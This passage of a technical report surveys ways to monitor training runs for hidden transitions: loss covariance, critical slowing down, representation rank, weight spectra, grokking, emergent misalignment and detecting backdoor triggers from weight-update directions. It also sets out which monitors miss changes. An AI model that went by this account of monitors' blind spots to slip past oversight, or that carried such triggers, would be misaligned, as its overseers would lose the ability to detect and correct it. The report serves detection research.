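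Ordinary learning also makes losses move together. If the four independent losses each fall steadily by 2 over the window, the shared decline raises the largest eigenvalue from 1 to 2.33. Subtracting the trend first would remove this effect, but it might also remove the start of a real change. Without that step, the method detects any coordinated learning, sudden or gradual.

The calculation takes little compute because each measurement needs one forward pass over the probe set and the matrix is small. Hennick and Corlouer also describe a version for the first few steps of training, before a window has filled. It adds small random changes to the current weights and computes the covariance of the losses across the altered copies.

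### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for similar warnings in fish stocks, forests and ocean currents. Most of their methods rely on critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as its current state becomes less stable.

A simple model of training shows why this produces a warning. Suppose that along one direction, the weights lie near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature h. If x is the distance from the bottom and η the learning rate, one step of gradient descent gives

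xₜ₊₁ = φ xₜ + noise, with φ = 1 − ηh

The noise comes from the random choice of batches. The autocorrelation, here the correlation between x at one step and the next, equals φ. The variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ². If the valley flattens, h approaches zero and φ approaches 1.

| φ | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance of x, as a multiple of the noise variance |
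|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

If a loss valley flattens gradually before the network moves to a new solution, the autocorrelation and variance both grow before the move. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) describes the same mechanism for networks of many connected parts, and warns that it produces both false positives and false negatives.

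An abrupt transition may give no such warning. If a ridge separates two valleys, an unusual series of batches can push the weights over it even though the curvature of the first valley has not changed and φ has stayed at 0.5. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) distinguishes such jumps caused by noise from jumps that occur because conditions change too fast for the system to follow, and notes that slowing down may be weak or absent in both. Even when a state loses stability gradually, the usual signals may appear only very close to the transition, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

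Training schedules can also cause false alarms. Many runs lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, as Open-1B did. In the simple model, this would raise φ from 0.9 to 0.99 with no change in the valley, and a chart of the autocorrelation would raise an alarm. However, the noise also shrinks with the learning rate, and the variance of x would fall to about a tenth. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends checking that variance and autocorrelation show the same trend, which would prevent this false alarm. It also advises using windows in which the series is roughly stationary, which is hard to arrange just after a change in the training data. Clarke et al. (2026) found, in a simple model with strongly connected locations, that warnings over time were reliable only while outside conditions changed slowly compared with the system itself.

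The rule can also fail if the curvature grows instead of shrinking, because φ approaches −1 as ηh approaches 2. The weights then overshoot the bottom at each step. The variance grows but the autocorrelation falls, so a monitor that waits for both to rise would miss this instability. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study transitions of this type in *Predicting the onset of period-doubling bifurcations via dominant eigenvalue extracted from autocorrelation*. They point out that variance and autocorrelation have no practical threshold at which a transition is imminent, whereas the size of a system's dominant eigenvalue has a threshold of 1. In the simple model, this eigenvalue is φ. But a large network has billions of directions, and the loss on a given probe example may hardly depend on the one that is becoming unstable.

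### Tests on known transitions

Hennick and Corlouer expect their statistic to rise before both gradual and abrupt transitions. When a valley flattens in one direction, the losses that depend on that direction fluctuate more widely. In an abrupt transition, the weights first turn toward a new direction and then grow along it, and the losses start to move together during the turn. This second signal appears after the transition has begun, so it isn't really a forecast. Hennick compares it to detecting the first seed of a new phase in a material before the rest of the material changes.

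The method was tested in four settings. The first was deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions between them, so theorists understand their training unusually well. The second was grokking. The third was the formation of induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it then will follow again. The fourth was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The next section covers how that change appears in weights and gradients.

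The spectral heat capacity gave an early signal in all four settings with practically no tuning, which is encouraging because the settings are so different. But almost all the transitions were already known and reproducible, so Hennick and Corlouer knew where to look for a spike. An engineer who sees a spike in a live run has to decide whether anything will follow. Researchers can use known transitions to measure how often the signal comes first, but to estimate the false alarm rate they also need long stretches of training in which nothing of interest happens.

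Researchers can sometimes get a clearer warning of a change when they know the mechanism behind it. Bau Lab's course notes describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 113. The network first stored the answers like a lookup table and later built a general method out of periodic functions. By disabling each mechanism in turn at successive checkpoints, the researchers could measure its strength and predict when the model would generalize before its score on unseen sums improved. This only works if someone has already worked out the mechanism, which is also a limitation of monitors built for known faults.

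A more general measure of grokking gave no advance warning. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) tracks a quantity, D, that describes how bursts of change during training grow with model size. For random data, D is 1. On addition modulo 59, D was 1.12 before the model generalized and 0.92 afterwards. On another simple task, it rose from below 1 to above 1. In both cases, D crossed 1 when the model generalized. Since the direction depends on the task, a chart of D would need both upper and lower limits.

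### Phases in the geometry of representations

A team can also measure the activity inside the network, which may change before the outputs do. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called a representation, and the last layer's representation determines the model's prediction. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) propose in *Spectral Lens* using the spectra of this activity and of gradients to diagnose what the training loss can hide.

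The broadest evidence comes from *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which analysed public checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. The study ran 15,000 pieces of web text through each checkpoint and collected the last layer's representation of each piece's final token. It then computed the effective rank of these representations, using squared singular values. A low effective rank means that the representations vary mainly in a few directions. A second measure, α, describes how quickly the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix decline. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), a larger α means that the variation is concentrated in fewer directions.

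The loss fell almost steadily throughout, but the effective rank went through three phases:

| Phase | Effective rank | What the model was learning |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, while the learning rate rises | Falls quickly | Its output is still repetitive and ignores the context |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Its predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data |
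| Compression | Falls again | Its answers to factual questions improve sharply |

The pattern appeared at every model size, in the intermediate layers as well as the last, and with several different collections of text. Li and colleagues also reproduced it in a tiny linear model, where the compression phase appeared only when some tokens were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens to predict. Both conditions hold for practically every language model, so the phases are probably a normal part of training. A chart with a fixed centre line would therefore raise alarms in healthy runs. The number of phases also isn't fixed, since Li and colleagues saw signs of further expansion and compression late in the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

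A measurement like this takes little computation. Fifteen thousand pieces of up to 512 tokens come to at most 7.7 million tokens, and a forward pass takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text. A thousand measurements would add less than 0.1% to the computation of a run of four trillion tokens, roughly the length of the OLMo-2 runs.

The link between effective rank and ability is less clear. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was higher at checkpoints with a lower effective rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 in six models. But accuracy rose throughout training while the rank fell during the long final phase, and any two such trends will be correlated. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

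Another of their experiments suggests that the effective rank could miss the loss of directions the model needs. Removing the ten strongest directions from the representations of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model left its SciQ accuracy at about 85%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Much of what the model needs must therefore be in the weaker directions. The effective rank includes every direction but weights each by its variance, so a direction with 0.01% of the variance could disappear and change the effective rank by only about 0.1%.

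After pretraining, the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter model rose during training on example answers and on human preferences, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. It had become more reliable on some problems but had lost the ability to find rare solutions to others, a loss that an ordinary score would not reveal. This is close to what an internal monitor is supposed to detect, but Li and colleagues found it by testing the model, and they could not have identified which ability had narrowed from the effective rank alone.

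### The probe set decides what can be seen

The main objection to this approach is that it can detect a change only if the change affects the model's behaviour or representations on at least one of the chosen examples. Hennick makes the same point and adds that it applies to every method whose alarms are meant to be interpretable.

A small random sample of sums covers nearly everything for a model that only adds numbers, but it is easy to miss rare behaviours when sampling general text. If a new behaviour affects one example in a thousand, a random probe set of 200 examples has an 18% chance of containing an affected example. The covariance method needs at least two, and the chance of that is under 2%. Raising it to 95% would take about 4,700 examples, and even then, two losses moving together among thousands would hardly change the overall spectrum.

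A team can instead choose examples for the behaviours it worries about. Hennick describes a legal assistant trained on historical court opinions from which the developers have removed openly racist material. The remaining opinions may still describe defendants' remorse or upbringing differently depending on race, and the model may learn this late in training, while its benchmark scores look fine. A team that anticipated this could include pairs of cases that differ only in the defendant's race and track the difference between the model's answers. For something as broad as deception, nobody knows how to check that a few dozen examples are representative. The probe examples must stay out of the training data, or the model may memorize them.

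Weight statistics avoid this problem because they need no examples. Xu's analysis of recent weight updates uses only saved checkpoints, and in small models it gave 600 to 1,700 steps of warning before grokking on modular arithmetic and two artificial language tasks. A team could run the same analysis without having guessed what the model was about to learn, which helps in catching unexpected changes.

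A shift in the spectrum of a weight matrix with millions of entries can trigger an alarm, but it gives engineers little idea of what the model now does differently. They need further tests or interpretability tools to find out. The covariance method provides a starting point, because each eigenvalue comes with a list of how strongly each probe example takes part in the movement. In the example with two losses rising as the other two fall, the list is ½, ½, −½, −½. An engineer can read the four examples and look for what separates the first pair from the second.

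## Do changes in what a model does show up in its weight statistics?

Changes in what a model does don't have to show up in its weight statistics. A matrix can change what it does to nearly every input while its norm and all its singular values stay the same. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) doubles the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second alone. Rotating every output by 90 degrees gives the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (2, 0), which has the same norm and singular values.

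| Matrix | Output for the input (1, 0) | L2 norm | Singular values | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 0) | 2.24 | 2 and 1 | 1.25 |
| D followed by the rotation | (0, 2) | 2.24 | 2 and 1 | 1.25 |

The same holds for any matrix W and any rotation R. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix,

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

Singular values depend only on this product, so rotating the outputs can't change them or anything computed from them. Rotating the inputs doesn't either.

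The rotation does change some other statistics. The trace of D falls from 3 to 0 and the average entry from 0.75 to 0.25, and Hu and colleagues included both statistics in their panel. The update between the two matrices has a norm of 3.16, larger than the norm of D. A chart of update sizes would therefore show the rotation, but ordinary training constantly produces updates, and we can't tell from an update's size whether it rotated or stretched the matrix.

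Weight statistics can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. This happens when someone doubles the query matrix and halves the key matrix, or adds the same vector to all of a router's weight vectors. Normalization layers, which rescale a vector to a standard length, create more such cases. In models that normalize the queries and keys, doubling the query matrix alone has no effect, because the normalization removes the factor of two. If the model normalizes only the input to the query matrix, doubling the matrix still doubles every attention score. Whether a change in a matrix's norm affects behaviour therefore depends on what comes directly after the matrix.

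A rotation can be harmless too. In an attention layer, the output matrix W_o processes what the value matrix W_v produces, so only their product matters. For a rotation R, replacing W_v by W_v R and W_o by Rᵀ W_o leaves the product unchanged but changes nearly every entry of both matrices. Control charts on the trace or the average entry could therefore raise a false alarm.

So a control chart on weight statistics can miss a change in behaviour, or raise an alarm when behaviour hasn't changed. Its usefulness in practice depends on which kinds of change training tends to produce.

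### Grokking and the weight norm

Researchers have studied the weight norm most closely in grokking, or delayed generalization. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) trained networks with up to 960,000 parameters on modular addition and division, and tracked the norm in 20 runs. Fourteen of those runs had a real delay between memorization and generalization. The norm fell during the delay in all 14, and in the median run the norm at generalization was 42% of its value at memorization.

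That is a large change, but it would be hard to turn into an alarm. The norm fell steadily, with no jump when the network generalized. Kataria conjectures that a network generalizes once its norm reaches a threshold somewhere between 30% and 50% of its value at memorization, but in about a quarter of the runs the norm at generalization was above 54% of that value. Kataria also picked the runs by how long they took to generalize, so the study had no comparison runs in which the norm fell but the network never generalized.

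The threshold can be much sharper when the other settings are fixed. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on addition modulo 59. The weight norm at generalization was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the network saw 30% or 65% of all sums during training. Changing the learning rate tenfold also barely changed the norm. But it was 49 with strong weight decay and 63 with weak, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus grew from 29 to 97. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports more variation across five networks of the same width, with a standard deviation of 14.5% of the mean. A team could use such a threshold only if it had already trained very similar networks.

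Truong and colleagues then tested whether the network needs to reach that norm. After every step, they rescaled the weights to keep the norm at a fixed multiple of its usual value at generalization. The networks still generalized, but the time they took grew roughly as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the multiple, so raising ρ by 0.1 about doubled the time. A chart of the total norm would have been flat throughout these runs, even though the networks went from memorizing sums to solving new ones.

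In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), however, networks trained without weight decay generalized while their norm grew continuously. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites two more studies in which this happened, one of them on images of handwritten digits. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the timing of generalization depends on the effective learning rate, roughly the size of the updates relative to the size of the weights. The researchers could trigger generalization at chosen moments by raising this rate. Weight decay also raises it by shrinking the weights, which would explain why a falling norm so often accompanies grokking without being necessary for it.

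Normalization layers, which practically all large language models have, are a further obstacle. When Truong and colleagues added them to a small transformer, the total norm of the weights no longer had a characteristic value when the model generalized, and only the norm of the output matrix still did.

The size of recent updates isn't a clearer signal. An informal experiment in a blog post measured how far the weights of three small public transformers moved between checkpoints. The movement changed markedly around when induction heads formed in the two- and three-layer models. But it also did so in the one-layer model, which doesn't form induction heads, and later swings, probably due to changes in the learning rate, were larger. The blogger also logged gradient norms while training a ResNet, a standard image classifier, for 800 passes through its data. The norms rose and fell in several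 layers, but there was no known moment of sudden generalization to compare them with.

### A late collapse of generalization

A network that has learned to generalize can later lose that ability. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network with about 200,000 weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Accuracy on unseen images peaked after about a million steps and then fell to roughly 50%, while accuracy on the training images stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking.

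The norm rose throughout the run, so it didn't mark the collapse, but two statistics from WeightWatcher, an open-source tool for analysing weight spectra, did. One is α, the exponent of a power law, λ^(−α), that the tool fits to the distribution of the largest eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. A small α means that a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. According to the theory behind the tool, the ideal value is 2 and anything lower is a sign of overfitting.

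The other statistic is the number of "correlation traps", which the tool counts as follows:

1. Shuffle the entries of the matrix at random. This destroys any pattern among them but keeps their sizes.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix.
3. Count those well above the largest eigenvalue that pure noise with the same spread would give.

| Statistic | 100,000 steps, before generalization | 1 million steps, at peak accuracy | 10 million steps, after the collapse |
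|---|---|---|---|
| α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single very large weight can cause one of these traps. In the first layer, which has 200 by 784 entries, one weight reached −14.78. If the other weights kept roughly their initial standard deviation of 0.165, the formula for pure noise gives a largest singular value of 0.165 × (√200 + √784), or about 7. That one weight raises the largest singular value to at least 14.78, wherever the shuffle puts it. An alarm on the largest absolute weight in each layer might therefore have caught the same collapse without computing any eigenvalues, but Prakash and Martin didn't test this.

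α probably would not have given any warning, because Prakash and Martin report that it fell below 2 just after accuracy dropped. The direction in which α moves also depends on the task. A small transformer trained on modular addition also lost accuracy, from 97% to 68%, and developed traps, but its α rose from 2 instead of falling. With weight decay, the digit network developed two traps in the first layer and one in the second, even though its accuracy fell only slightly.

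Many layers of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two large OpenAI models, also have an α below 2. Prakash and Martin suggest that this may hurt the models in unpredictable ways. But both models work, so a fixed limit of 2 would raise alarms about useful models. In the two small experiments, ordinary test examples revealed the collapse anyway. The weight statistics would be useful where nobody has suitable test examples.

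### Emergent misalignment in weights and gradients

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples, is closer to what safety researchers worry about. They often study it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. In the simplest case, the addition to a matrix is θuvᵀ, like the planted direction in the noise example, so there is very little to monitor and a change should be easy to find.

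Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained in this way switched sharply to misaligned behaviour, and that signs of the switch appeared in the gradient norm and in the direction of the trained weights. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them.

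To find sudden turns, they took the trained vector v at step t and compared where it had been five steps earlier with where it was five steps later:

cosine similarity of (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The measure is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction. It spiked once, around step 200, and the spike did not line up with the misalignment scores. In the later phases, the model's behaviour changed again without a comparable spike, and the measure rose and fell whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm also spiked briefly near step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious. It spiked again near steps 700 and 1,400, where they had switched the training data, so it mainly reflected changes they already knew about.

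Rao and colleagues compare turns measured in the model with the smallest possible addition against misalignment scores from a model with a larger one, which weakens the comparison. The behaviour was also difficult to measure. At first, a short phase of safe training seemed to make the model immune to later misalignment. Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

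A model's behavior may often change without any sharp switch to detect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on several harmful datasets. In most cases, misalignment grew as the loss on the training examples fell, and different learning-rate schedules made little difference. The training loss therefore follows this change, but engineers want the loss to fall, so a falling loss doesn't warn them that the model is also becoming harmful elsewhere.

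### Reinforcement learning barely moves the spectrum

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the clearest example of a useful change that the spectrum hardly reflects. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the singular values were almost identical afterwards, and the strongest directions had turned only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed both much more. The same difference appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model, even though the two methods had brought it to a similar level in mathematics. A chart of the spectrum would therefore have reflected the training method much more than the model's improvement.

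Reinforcement learning moves singular values little mainly because its updates are small. Huang and colleagues cite an inequality showing that no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the update. Zhu and colleagues also found that between 36% and 92% of the weights in models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters hadn't changed at all after reinforcement learning, compared with at most 19% after supervised fine-tuning.

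Rounding accounts for part of this. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a stored weight of 0.6 doesn't change until an update is large enough to round it to the next representable number. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed fixed began to change. A team that computes its statistics from 16-bit checkpoints can therefore miss slow changes that a 32-bit copy of the weights would show.

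Which weights change is also a poor guide to what a model has learned. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one layer, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. They then rotated W_v and W_o in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing its outputs, and in one of those layers they also reordered the attention heads. The overlap with a run from the unmodified model fell to the level of chance in those two layers and stayed high in all the others. Which weights change therefore depends heavily on the starting weights, even when the model learns the same thing.

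The update itself, ΔW, has more structure. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that, throughout its tests, one singular value of ΔW was much larger than the others, the next few dropped quickly, and the rest declined almost in a straight line. The direction with the largest singular value produced most of the improvement in reasoning, although it made up only a small part of the update's total size. A chart of ΔW could therefore show the effect of reinforcement learning where a chart of the full weights would stay flat. But if the pattern is the same whatever the model learns, it can't distinguish a wanted change from an unwanted one.

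### The directions of an update

Singular values give only the strength of each direction in an update. The directions themselves, the vectors u and v, carry more information about what the model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used them to look for backdoors, secret trigger phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one, for two matrices in every layer.
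2. Take the 20 strongest output directions of each difference.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its internal activity and each direction.
4. Flag any later conversation that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

This is a control chart whose limits are the most extreme values so far. Its false alarm rate follows from a counting argument that doesn't require normally distributed data. If n ordinary conversations come in random order, the newest has a 1/n chance of being the highest on a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes 256,000 conversations. The true rate can be much lower, because one odd conversation often falls outside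 several ranges at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the method on models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic, to see whether it could flag conversations about that topic.

| Models | Target conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, eight setups | 93% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| Backdoors, one further setup | 67% | 0.24% |
| Erased topics, three models | 36%, 91% and 95% | 0.7% to 1.8% |

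The trigger words in the setup with the 67% result included "2024" and "OpenAI", which Zhong and Raghunathan think were too common in the ordinary conversations. The result was much better with different trigger words.

These rates are shares of conversations, not of training runs or checkpoints. The method raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger, which may be long after the model learned to respond to it. Zhong and Raghunathan also compared finished models, not successive checkpoints of one run. Still, their results are the best evidence in this section that a specific new behaviour can leave a readable trace in the weights.

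The results also support charting weight updates instead of full weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the original model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

The directions can reveal habits nobody was looking for. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model summarize the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for similar models from two other developers. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, while the other two used them in 26% and 6%. But the method doesn't detect everything a model was trained on. About 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning examples for OLMo, one of the other models, were political, and none of its summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan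 suggest that those examples may not have changed its behaviour.

### Skills learned while the loss looks smooth

In pretraining, there is no finished original to subtract, and the model learns many things at once. Some changes leave the loss curve smooth, as K2-Horizon's temporary drops in benchmark scores did. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such changes happen all the time, but that averaging hides them. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in the loss by example and by direction of movement in the space of all weights. For a direction b, the contribution to one example is approximately

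(distance the weights moved along b) × (slope of that example's loss along b)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along b, and the slope is −2 for one example and +2 for another. The first loss falls by 0.2 and the second rises by 0.2, so the average doesn't change at all. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curves strongly, and grouped examples whose contributions changed at similar times.

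One test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but couldn't isolate the skill of carrying a one. In the best group for that skill, 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the main breakthrough came after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the POLCA groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

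Kangaslahti and colleagues date a "breakthrough" to the moment when the curve accelerates most. Even a very gradual curve has such a moment, so the 35.5% measures how many groups changed late, and some of those changes may have been gradual.

Monitoring a training run with POLCA also requires example texts, curvature calculations and frequent measurements, taken every 20 steps in the addition experiment. Kangaslahti and colleagues name the curvature calculations and the checkpoint frequency as the main obstacles to using it on larger models. They didn't record norms or singular values, so it's unknown whether any ordinary weight statistic changed when the model learned to carry a one.

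### Changes seen, missed and untested

| Result | Change | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in the full weights | Grokking with weight decay | Under 1 million parameters |
| Seen in the full weights | Late collapse of generalization | About 200,000 parameters, plus a small transformer |
| Seen in the full weights | Two failed Pythia runs | 410 million |
| Seen in the full weights | Supervised fine-tuning | 14 billion |
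| Seen in updates | Injected attention fault | 8 billion |
| Seen in the directions of an update | Backdoors and erased topics | About 7 billion |
| Missed by the total norm | Grokking with the norm held fixed | Under 1 million |
| Nearly missed by the full spectrum | Reinforcement learning | 14 billion |
| Missed by gradient norm and turning | Onset of emergent misalignment | 14 billion |
| Untested | Skills learned under a smooth loss | No weight statistics recorded |

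Most of the changes that researchers saw in the full weights were also easy to detect without examining the weights. Test accuracy reveals grokking and its collapse, the failed Pythia runs had loss spikes, and a team knows when it is fine-tuning a model. The attention fault is the main exception, because the rank of the updates fell thousands of steps before the loss rose. A team would badly want to catch emergent misalignment early, but the signals tested for it so far have failed. Nobody in these studies charted the full spectrum of the updates while a model was becoming misaligned, although with LoRA that experiment would need little compute. The largest pretraining run in the table used a model with 8 billion parameters, and researchers introduced its fault deliberately.

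## Can a normal range be set for a run that keeps changing?

To call a value unusual, engineers need a baseline, the values a statistic would take if nothing unexpected were happening. In a factory the baseline is usually constant, because a machine is supposed to make the same part all day. Training is supposed to change the model, and the team also changes the training conditions during the run, so the baseline changes too.

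*K2-Horizon* documents many such changes in one run. The flagship's pre-training had two phases with different data, both on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Mid-training had four stages, with sequences of 32,000 tokens in the first, 128,000 in the second and 512,000 in the last two. During the first stage, the learning rate also fell to 10% of its peak. Before mid-training, the team replaced the model's weights with the average of the last few checkpoints. The average of several vectors can't be longer than their mean length, so this normally lowers the weight norm without any training.

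Some teams also reset the optimizer at such a switch, which sets AdamW's running averages back to zero. On the next step, AdamW moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. A chart of update sizes could then raise an alarm even though the team planned the reset.

### Norms that rise, fall, or do both

Weight norms drift even within a single phase of training, and the direction differs between models. In Open-1B, the norms of two families of matrices grew and then levelled off. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a blog post by the AI safety company Conjecture, describes Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The norms of their feed-forward matrices rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined. The decline was smaller in larger models, and in the largest the norms practically levelled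 off.

By contrast, *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) found that the norm fell throughout training in OLMo 7B 0724. Merrill had earlier seen norms grow in T5, an older language model, and suggests that the difference may come from the weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer or the model size. Although the OLMo weights shrank overall, the largest ones moved further from the median. A second measure of outliers, the L2 norm relative to the L1 norm, fell at first, then rose after step 40,000. A normal range extrapolated from its early trend would have triggered an alarm in an ordinary run.

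### Why gradient norms rise late in training

One common kind of drift, a steep rise in the gradient norm toward the end of a long run, looks like trouble but has a good explanation. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) traces the rise to the combination of weight decay, normalization layers and a falling learning rate.

Suppose a normalization layer directly follows a weight matrix. Doubling the matrix then leaves the output unchanged, so the loss has no slope in the direction of the weights themselves. The gradient g is therefore perpendicular to the weights w. By Pythagoras' theorem, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay d changes the squared norm of the weights from ‖w‖² to

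(1 − ηd)² ‖w‖² + η² ‖g‖²

Weight decay shrinks the first term and the gradient adds the second. Leaving out a tiny term, the two effects balance when

‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2d / η)

If the schedule lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, the ratio at balance rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, even though nothing is wrong.

A real run falls behind this prediction near the end, because a lower learning rate also slows the approach to the new balance. The weights need roughly 1/(ηd) steps to adjust. In Open-1B, weight decay removed 0.0045% of each weight per step at the peak learning rate, so adjusting would take about 22,000 steps. At a tenth of the peak rate, it would take about 220,000 steps, more than twice the length of the run.

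Defazio trained a model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, and its gradient norm more than doubled toward the end. A run of 10 billion tokens is too short to show this rise, so using one as a reference would have given the wrong baseline. Multiplying the weight decay by the current learning rate divided by the peak learning rate keeps the equilibrium ratio of gradient norm to weight norm constant. This correction removed most of the rise in gradient norm, made the weight norm much steadier and lowered the loss. A team can therefore remove some of the drift instead of modelling it.

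Defazio's derivation is exact only for plain gradient descent and needs further approximations for AdamW. Most matrices in a transformer also aren't directly followed by a normalization layer. A falling learning rate isn't the only possible cause of a rising gradient norm. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which uses a method that needs no learning-rate schedule, the gradient norm more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier with 0.002.

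### Letting the centre line move

Fixed limits fail quickly when a statistic has a trend. If the statistic rises by 0.1 standard deviations per sample, its mean reaches a three-sigma limit after 30 samples, but ordinary scatter triggers the first alarm at about the eighteenth sample on average. With one sample every 100 steps, that is a false alarm after about 1,800 steps.

An EWMA can serve as a moving centre line, but it lags behind a steady trend by slope × (1 − λ)/λ. A smaller λ increases the lag, and a larger one makes the line adapt faster to a fault:

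| λ | Lag behind a trend of 0.1σ per sample | Samples until the line absorbs half of a lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4σ | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9σ | 7 |
| 0.03 | 3.2σ | 23 |
| 0.01 | 9.9σ | 69 |

With λ = 0.03, the value used in the ZClip method, healthy measurements would on average lie more than three standard deviations from the centre line. With λ = 0.2, healthy measurements would lie close to the centre line, but faulty measurements would also lie close to it a few samples after the fault began.

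A rolling median has the same weakness. After a lasting shift, the median becomes one of the new values once they fill more than half of its window. The K2-Horizon spike counts used a window of 1% of the run, so in the 7B model a lasting rise would have counted as normal after about 5,500 steps. That is acceptable for loss spikes because they are brief, but an internal reorganization lasts. If the chart doesn't raise an alarm before the median reaches the new level, it probably never will.

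### Charting what a trend leaves over

Another option is to fit a curve to past values, extend it, and chart the residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the curve. Conjecture found the Pythia norms so smooth that it suggested fitting curves to predict later values.

The further ahead the curve extends, the less reliable it is. Suppose engineers fit a straight line to 50 independent samples with a standard deviation of σ. One hundred samples later, the error in the line itself has a standard deviation of about 1.2σ, even if the true trend is straight. Refitting the line regularly keeps that error small, but each new fit includes any change that has happened since the last one.

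The shape of the curve matters even more. A straight line fitted to a Pythia feed-forward norm before its peak would have kept rising after the norm started to fall, so the residuals would have crossed the lower limit during normal training. A curve that allows for a peak avoids this, but whoever chooses the curve has to know beforehand that a peak is coming.

Charting the change from one sample to the next doesn't require fitting a curve, because a steady trend becomes a constant. However, a lasting jump then appears in only one value, and the noise is √2 times as large. A jump of one standard deviation in the original series becomes a value 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is too small for any reasonable limit to catch.

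### Limits that follow the schedule

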